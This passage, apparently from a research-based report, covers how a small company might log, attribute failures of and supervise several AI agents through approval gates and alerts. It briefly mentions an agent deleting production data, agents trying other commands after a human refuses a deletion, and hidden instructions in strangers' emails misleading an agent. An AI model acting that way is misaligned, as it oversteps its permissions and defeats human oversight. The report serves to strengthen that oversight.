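| 3 | Monday, 9:00:20 | Outreach agent, O-58 | Changes the subscription | Version 8: unsubscribed, "trial" |
| 4 | Monday, 9:00:45 | Marketing agent, M-31 | Saves the whole contact | Version 9: subscribed, "lapsed" |
| 5 | Tuesday, 10:00:00 | Marketing agent, M-32 | Selects all subscribers for the newsletter | Version 9 |
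| 6 | Tuesday, 10:04:10 | Marketing agent, M-32 | Submits the newsletter; the marketer approves it | Not involved |
| 7 | Tuesday, 10:05:00 | Sending service, M-32 | Checks the contact again and sends the newsletter | Version 9 |

The engineer starts at line 7 and works backwards. The newsletter went to the vet because version 9 listed her as a subscriber, and line 4 records the change that created version 9. The engineer then searches for the other entries under M-31. The only earlier one for this contact is line 1, where the agent read version 7, so the agent overwrote version 8 without having read it.

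She can use the same pattern to measure the damage, by searching for every save in which the task overwrote a newer version than the one it had last read. If M-31 labelled 60 contacts that morning, she might find two more people who unsubscribed and are about to get another newsletter.

### The same investigation with a shared login

The marketing agent currently shares its database account with the marketer and the support staff. Suppose one of the support staff also opened the vet's record on Monday, for an unrelated reason. Without separate identities or task identifiers, the database history would record that access under the same account the agent uses.

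| Time | Account | Action | Contact record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Shared | Reads the contact | Version 7: subscribed |
| 9:00:20 | Outreach agent | Changes the subscription | Version 8: unsubscribed |
| 9:00:31 | Shared | Reads the contact | Version 8: unsubscribed |
| 9:00:45 | Shared | Saves the contact | Version 9: subscribed |

It now looks as if someone read the unsubscribe at 9:00:31 and deliberately reversed it 14 seconds later. That could have been correct, if the vet had phoned to say she had changed her mind. The new "lapsed" label suggests that the marketing agent made the change, but the other four users can change labels too. The founder can ask all four, but they may not remember, and the agent's tool will keep overwriting records in the meantime.

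### Which agent caused it, and who authorised it?

What caused an action and who authorised it are separate questions. The marketing agent caused the vet to receive an extra newsletter. The marketer had authorised the labelling and approved the newsletter, but nobody had authorised the agent to resubscribe the vet.

The company may know which agent acted but not on whose behalf. Reid and colleagues give three reasons: the agent uses a shared credential, it serves several people without recording who asked for each task, or its identity isn't linked to a named owner. They suggest assigning responsibility to roles in advance. In the example company, the marketer could be responsible for the tasks she gives the marketing agent, and an engineer could be responsible for how the agent's tools save records.

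Missing records can prevent the company from finding the agent that caused an outcome. For example, if the outreach agent's vendor doesn't export inputs, the log may show that the agent promised a discount but not the email that prompted it.

Even complete records can leave the decisive step unclear. Suppose a reviewing agent had approved the newsletter that wrongly announced text reminders. Under one common definition, the decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure, which here is the deployment agent's ambiguous note. Chen and colleagues would instead blame the reviewing agent, because its job was to catch such mistakes and the failure was still avoidable at that point.

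If two agents each stay within their own limit for spam reports but together exceed Google's threshold, neither agent alone is at fault, and the log can show only that both contributed.

Reid and colleagues say that better record-keeping can solve the first two problems, but that seems too optimistic for the problem of unclear steps. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three vetted experts complete logs of 289 agent runs. The experts disagreed about which steps had caused the failure in up to about 60 per cent of cases, partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task.

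### Can a model find the faulty step?

Reading logs takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours, or just under half an hour per failure, labelling the agent and step responsible. They were initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

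The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It was best at naming the right agent when it read the whole log at once (53.5 per cent of cases), and best at naming the right step when it read one step at a time (14.2 per cent). Choosing a step at random would have been right about 11.6 per cent of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the model almost never found the right step.

Results have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used information from earlier ones, mark suspicious steps and trace their effects before deciding what caused the failure. In one case, a web-browsing agent retrieved a film ranking correctly, a second agent overlooked a film in it, and the final answer repeated the resulting miscount. DeFA correctly traced the error to the second agent. The table shows the percentage of Who&When failures that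 each method attributed correctly.

| Method | Model | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | GPT-4o | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| One step at a time | GPT-4o | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Whole log at once | GLM-5.2 | 62.5 | 17.9 |
| One step at a time | GLM-5.2 | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3 | 52.7 |

The two studies calculate their averages differently, so comparisons between GPT-4o and GLM-5.2 are rough, but the mapping seems to account for more of the gain than the newer model does. A log with task identifiers and input sources would already contain many of the links that DeFA has to infer.

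Deng and colleagues report even higher scores on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, of up to 85 per cent for identifying the agent at fault and 80 per cent for identifying the faulty step. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's 12,326 failures come from successful runs into which its creators inserted one error. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the wording of inserted errors can give them away. In two of the benchmark's eight text-based systems, a simple program that examined the words of each step separately found the faulty step 95 to 100 per cent of the time.

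DeFA may not rely on such clues, because the models that did in Xu and Gao's tests had been trained on the benchmark's answers, and DeFA's models had not. But on another benchmark, a similar word-based program found 66 per cent of inserted errors and only 20 per cent of natural ones. A company's failures are natural, so the scores on the original Who&When are probably a better guide. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) also reports that on every benchmark it examined, either always blaming the first step or always blaming the last was a strong strategy.

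A tool that misses the faulty step about half the time can suggest where to look but shouldn't be used to decide who was at fault. When In and colleagues ran a model several times on the same log, it produced different explanations, which matched the views of different experts. The engineer could treat these explanations as possible causes and check each one against the record versions. Counts over many failures may be more reliable than single verdicts. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one system, although they were often wrong about individual cases.

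### Which events should wake someone?

Most log entries need no immediate attention. If the three agents produce 2,000 entries a day and a rule wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, staff will get 20 false alarms a day, or about 600 a month. If a real emergency happens once a month, they will probably have stopped reading the alerts by then.

Nobody seems to have tested which alerts suit a small company with several agents. A reasonable rule is to wake someone only if the harm may grow before morning and a person can do something about it.

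| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes production data or a backup | Wake someone |
| An agent creates a new key or widens its own access | Wake someone |
| Entries stop arriving, or someone tries to delete the log | Wake someone |
| A release fails and the automatic rollback fails too | Wake someone |
| A sending or spending limit stops an agent | Tell the responsible person in the morning |
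| An agent changes a contact from unsubscribed to subscribed | Hold marketing mail to that contact until someone has checked |
| A tool call fails and the retry succeeds | Count it in a weekly summary |

Missing entries are easy to overlook because a broken log looks much like one from a period with little activity. Each system can send a short test entry every five minutes, and an alert can go out when two in a row fail to arrive. If nobody responds within, say, 15 minutes, the alert should go to a second person.

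### Open standards and storage

If each agent's vendor uses its own log format, an engineer has to convert the logs to a common format before she can search them together. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is developing common names for the fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's identifier and version, the model it used, the conversation, the tokens consumed and any error. The fields for an agent call don't include a responsible person, an approval or the version of a customer record, so the company would have to add those.

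The standard is unfinished. The OpenTelemetry project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article published by a vendor (Wang, 2026). The founder can still ask vendors whether they export data in this format, but the field names may change.

Storage should cost little unless the company saves every input in full. A model usually receives the whole conversation again at each step. If a task has 40 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the saved inputs total 1,000 × (40 × 41) / 2 = 820,000 tokens, of which only 40,000 are new. At about four characters per token, saving every input for 100 such tasks a day would take about 120 gigabytes a year, compared with about 6 gigabytes for only the new text.

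At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year of full inputs would cost $2.40 a month. Services that make logs searchable can charge far more. OpenTelemetry advises against recording an agent's tool descriptions by default, because they can be large.

### Personal data and secrets in the log

A log of everything the agents read would contain customers' emails, private notes such as the one about a practice owner's illness, and sometimes passwords or keys. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information, and its conventions make recording them optional and off by default. Yet the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that leaving inputs out of the log makes failures much harder to explain.

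The company can reduce this conflict by keeping the message text in a separate store, with only a reference to it in the log. It could delete the text after 30 days and keep the rest of the entry for a year. If a customer asks the company to erase her data, an engineer can also delete her messages without altering the log. Entries should identify contacts by number and show only the fields that changed, not the whole record.

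Software should remove keys and passwords before it writes a log entry. It can recognise common formats but will miss some keys and passwords, so the engineer should replace any that get into the log. Otherwise the log becomes another file containing a working credential, like the one the PocketOS agent found.

The three agents shouldn't be able to read the log either. It contains information that some of them aren't allowed to see, and emails from strangers, which may include instructions. If the company uses a model to search the log for faulty steps, that model should have no tools for sending, changing or deleting anything.

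### What a log can't do

A log doesn't prevent anything unless a person or program acts on it. At PocketOS, even a perfect log would only have recorded the deletion. The vet's case left time to act, because her subscription changed back on Monday morning, 25 hours before the newsletter went out. A program that checked the log for such changes could have held the email.

Records can also go unread for a long time. When SaaStr connected 10K to its finances, the agent found two customers still paying $300 a month for a product the company hadn't supported in six years. The charges were presumably in the billing records all along, but nobody at SaaStr knew about them.

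A log also can't show actions in systems it doesn't cover. If an agent opens a webmail account through its browser and emails a prospect from it, the sending service won't record the email. Reid and colleagues recommend regularly choosing some finished tasks and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened and why. The example company could do this once a month with one task that involved two agents. If the reviewer can't explain where a price or a recipient list came from, the engineer knows which records to add.

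## How many agents can a few people supervise?

An approval gate holds an agent's action in software until a person approves it. Suppose the example company's three agents propose 300 actions a day and the gate holds them all. At two minutes each, the reviews take ten hours. One person who has an hour a day for reviews can check 30 actions.

If each agent proposes *A* actions a day, a share *s* of them needs approval, and each review takes *m* minutes, then a reviewer with *H* minutes a day can supervise *H* / (*A* × *s* × *m*) agents. With 60 minutes a day, 100 actions per agent and two minutes per review, the reviewer can supervise 0.3 / *s* agents. An hour is enough for all three agents if one action in ten needs approval, but for less than a third of one agent's work if every action does.

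### What happens when everything needs approval

If the reviewer spends two minutes on each request, she can read 30 of the day's 300 in her hour, which leaves 270 unread. After five days 1,350 are waiting. At an hour a day, that backlog alone would take her 45 days to clear, and many requests will be out of date before she reaches them. If she tries to review all 300 in her hour, she has 12 seconds for each.

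Many people choose speed over checking each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. The Decoder reports on another Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent.

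Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in works only while someone is watching the agents, which nobody at the example company does at night.

Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To see what people do with a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

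The testers were not working on their own projects, so staff protecting their own customers might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because the article promotes an automatic check that replaces most of these requests. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, but still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports less alarming but still poor results, with participants approving between 40 and 67 per cent of the requests that went beyond the agent's task. People who wrote their own permission rules blocked less of this overreach than people who answered requests one by one. The founder should therefore test any rules she writes on some bad actions before relying on them.

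Reviewers can also become less careful over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public repositories during 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent and comments per review fell by 22 per cent. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half.

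The agents' code may have improved during that time, which would justify more approvals, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. They favour habit as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

### Which actions need a person?

The company can sort actions with three questions. Can it fully undo the action at reasonable cost? Does the action affect only a few people? Would a mistake cost little? If all three answers are yes, the action can run automatically. If two are yes, staff check a sample of such actions afterwards. If one or none is yes, a person approves the action first. Whatever the answers, the company should forbid any action that would destroy its ability to trace mistakes or recover from them.

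The table applies this to ten actions, with invented daily numbers that add up to 300.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Reach | Cost of a mistake | Treatment | Times a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing agent labels a contact | Yes | One contact | Low | Automatic | 90 |
| Marketing agent rewords a help page | Yes | All visitors | Low | Sample afterwards | 10 |
| Marketing agent sends a newsletter | No | 2,400 people | High | Approve first | 1 |
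| Marketing agent starts an advertising campaign | Only the unspent part | Thousands of people | High | Approve first | 1 |
| Outreach agent records an unsubscribe | Yes | One contact | Low | Automatic | 9 |
| Outreach agent answers a prospect's question | No | One person | Usually low | Sample afterwards | 60 |
| Outreach agent starts on a new list of strangers | No | 100 people | High | Approve first | 1 |
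| Deployment agent changes code on staging | Yes | Engineers | Low | Automatic | 123 |
| Deployment agent releases code to production | The code, but not all its effects | All customers | High | Approve first | 5 |
| Deployment agent deletes a backup or log entry | No | The whole company | Very high | Forbid | 0 |

Eight actions a day now need approval, which takes 40 minutes at five minutes each. Checking ten of the 70 sampled actions, at two minutes each, takes another 20. The marketer, the founder and an engineer can divide this hour of work by subject. Five minutes is optimistic for a large code change, which could take the whole hour by itself.

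Sampling finds repeated mistakes but misses many single ones. If 5 per cent of actions of the sampled kinds go wrong, checking ten at random each day has about a 40 per cent chance of finding a mistake on any one day and about a 92 per cent chance over five days. The agents would be making three or four such mistakes a day during that time. The company has to either accept those mistakes or move that kind of action to "approve first".

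Software should sort each action by the tool it uses and the system it affects, without relying on the agent's description. A gate that relied on the PocketOS agent's guess would have treated its deletion as a staging change.

### What the reviewer sees

An approval step gives little protection if the reviewer can't tell what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval request gave them too little information. Requests often showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows anything inside the script.

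The example company's approval screen should state each action's effect in plain words, such as "deletes one field from 400 practices' records in production; recoverable only from backup". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether the user can recover from an action. It warns about software that adjusts permissions to match past decisions. Participants sometimes approved requests out of habit or under time pressure, and such software could loosen the rules based on those approvals.

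According to the same study, agents look for another way to do what was refused. If the engineer refuses a deletion, the agent may try a different command with the same effect. The refusal therefore has to cover every command with that effect, which is easiest when the agent's credential doesn't permit the deletion.

Approving a plan can replace many small approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to yes-or-no approval, along with letting people edit a proposed action and flagging irreversible actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Users seem to read plans more carefully, but this doesn't show that they catch more dangers, because some of them probably just wanted the work done differently.

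For a database change, the engineer could approve one plan that lists every step. Software would then hold any step that isn't on the list. Approvals should expire, perhaps at the end of the day, because the records they were based on can change. A request that nobody answers should lapse.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The company can copy Anthropic's method to check whether its reviewers are paying attention. Once a week, someone adds a fake request to the queue that contains an error the reviewer should notice, such as a newsletter from the wrong address or a release that deletes a field. Software blocks the request even if she approves it. She knows tests happen but not when, and she learns the result straight away.

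If a reviewer handles eight approvals a day, planting one error a week makes about one request in 40 a test. Over a quarter, the reviewer sees about 12 planted errors. Someone who catches 90 per cent of errors will probably miss one, while someone who does as badly as Anthropic's testers will miss about ten. Twelve tests are enough to identify a reviewer who approves nearly everything, but not to reliably tell a good reviewer from a fairly good one.

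The errors need to vary, or the reviewer will learn to look for just one kind. If she misses several, the company should first reduce the number of requests or make them clearer, because telling her to concentrate won't give her more time.

Yu and colleagues suggest sharing reviews among several people and having someone recheck the work after a long run of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing a reviewer who does not benefit from the approval. In the example company, the founder gains from every extra prospect, so a member of the support staff, who hear the complaints, could approve the outreach lists. The two engineers can take turns reviewing releases, but both also want those releases to go out.

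### How much supervision takes in practice

People seem to manage only a few agents closely at once. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of 16 people, participants ran an average of 3.25 coding agents in parallel with a special monitoring tool, about one more than without it. Most had little experience of this work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10 per cent of users of OpenAI's Codex run three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. That figure comes from OpenAI's own researchers and measures how many agents people run, not how well they check them.

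SaaStr gives the most detailed account of supervising business agents. In 2025, when it had just over 20 agents, it wrote that managing them took 30 per cent of its chief AI officer's time. That is about 12 hours of a 40-hour week. It said reviewing and adjusting them took a little over an hour a day in total, or about three minutes per agent, so much of the 12 hours presumably went on other work, such as setting up new agents.

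The agents also produced more suggestions than people could use. Staff could deal with three or four a day, so SaaStr began sorting the suggestions into critical, important and interesting, each with its own review schedule. SaaStr estimates that its agents cost more than $500,000 in the first year, including management and training.

In early 2026 SaaStr advised checking every agent every day, because after a week their output is out of date and many sit idle without new input. But its own staff work with only about six agents each day. The other agents either need less attention than SaaStr thought or get less than it recommends.

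SaaStr needs at least two weeks to add an agent, and its other agents get worse during that period because nobody has time for them. While staff were setting up Monaco, which finds and contacts new sponsors, some agents ran out of contacts and did nothing. Monaco wrote to 64 people and booked six meetings in its first week, so SaaStr considers the interruption worthwhile. It adds at most one and a half agents a month. At that pace, the example company would need at least two months to introduce its three agents.

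### Giving an agent more freedom in stages

SaaStr supervised 10K's invoicing for three deals before letting it work alone. Supervising it first was sensible, but three deals are a weak test. An agent that gets one invoice in ten wrong still has a 73 per cent chance of getting three right, and that chance only falls below 5 per cent at 29 invoices in a row. 10K has since sent one wrong invoice, but SaaStr doesn't report how many it has sent, so its error rate is unknown.

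The example company could introduce invoicing by the marketing agent in three stages. The agent would first prepare invoices without sending them, then send each one after approval, and finally send small ones without approval while the office manager checks a sample. A wrong invoice would move the agent back a stage. Any change to its model or instructions should also move it back, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

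SaaStr says that when it cut back on agents, it dropped the ones its staff had ignored. It also reports that every agent that embarrassed it had a broad job, while Agentforce, which only writes to neglected prospects, had not yet broken. This is one company's impression, and an agent with a narrow job has fewer chances to fail. A narrow job is also easier to review, because the reviewer knows what normal work looks like.

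### When only one person understands the agents

At SaaStr, losing the one employee who knew how the sales agents divided their contacts would have caused other problems too. When SaaStr asked its agents what would happen if she left, one of them, 10K, listed documents that existed only on a laptop. The sponsors' application also depended on her login. SaaStr now advises having at least two people who can manage all the agents.

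The example company depends on one of its engineers in the same way. The other engineer should have her own access to the cloud account, the passwords and the deployment agent. She should take over for one week each quarter, while the first engineer is still available to answer questions. The company should keep a page for each agent that records its job, access and limits, who approves its work and how to stop it. If both engineers are away, the deployment agent should work only on staging.

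### When do fewer agents do better?

A single agent has no handoffs and no other agents to interfere with. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, all with the same tools and a matched computing budget. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate when a team did the work, from the worst kind of team to the best.

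| Task | One agent's success rate (per cent) | Change with a team (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | +57 to +81 |
| Web research | 32 | −35 to +9 |
| Command-line tasks, such as running servers | 34 | −19 to +2 |
| Common business tasks | 63 | −11 to +6 |
| Fixing software | 52 | −15 to −2 |
| Planning steps in the game Minecraft | 57 | −70 to −39 |

On average, teams of agents did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent. Teams did well at financial analysis because agents could study regulation, company filings and operations separately and then combine their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, but a team used much of its budget discussing who would do what. Overall, teams took 58 to 515 per cent more turns than a single agent.

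Kim and colleagues suggest that if one agent already succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, using a team of agents is likely to make results worse. The business tasks were a partial exception, since the best kind of team improved results slightly. The evidence for the exact threshold is weaker in their stricter statistical tests, and the newest models they used were from 2025.

These teams shared a single task, while the example company's agents have different jobs. The results are a reason not to split the deployment agent into a planner, a programmer and a tester, but they don't show that one agent should handle marketing, outreach and deployment. They also don't give a best number of agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents, but total use kept rising as teams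 grew, and tokens don't measure the quality of the work.

Some jobs don't need an agent. If staff can write down the steps and exceptions are rare, a fixed workflow is cheaper and easier to check. For example, a reminder three days before a free trial ends needs only a date, a template and a check against the suppression list. Someone reviews that workflow when it is set up and whenever it changes, while an agent's work would need to be sampled every day. A model can still do one step in the workflow, such as sorting the replies.

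### 266 findings against 21

The most striking result in favour of teams of agents is from Anthropic's search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. It gave 45 agents running on Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which were valid and new. The team found 266 flaws, while agents working independently on assigned parts of the code found 21.

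The comparison is uneven because the team used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. The team still used fewer tokens per finding, about 100,000 compared with 310,000. But Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half of the team's findings were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per finding.

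Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the team missed nine that the independent agents found. Together, the two methods would have found more than either alone. The task also suits a team unusually well, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work, whereas a faulty database change can stop every agent that uses the database.

### Reasons to keep several agents

Separate agents can have separate access. If the example company merged its three agents into one, that agent would both read emails from strangers and hold the credentials for production. This would eliminate handoff errors, but a stranger who hid instructions in an email would need to mislead only one agent to reach every system the three could access. Keeping outreach separate from deployment is worth some extra supervision, provided the outreach agent can't freely pass tasks to the deployment agent.

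Separate agents can also work in parallel. The outreach agent can answer a prospect while the deployment agent spends an hour on a release. This saves less time if both then wait for the same reviewer.

Agents may be most valuable for work that nobody was doing. SaaStr asked QBee, the agent that looks after its roughly 150 sponsors, which of them were least likely to renew. Its staff had not examined that question in 14 years. QBee picked out accounts that had gone quiet and the one that had complained most. SaaStr graded the answer a B because QBee had no record of emails, calls or meetings. Even a mediocre list was useful, since staff had no other list and could check this one before contacting anyone.

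The company should probably keep the marketing and outreach agents separate, though this is a closer decision. A single agent could keep track of everyone it had written to, which would reduce duplicate emails, and the company would have one fewer agent to check. But the shared sending service already prevents most duplicates, and merging would let the agent that reads strangers' emails also change the website and send the newsletter.
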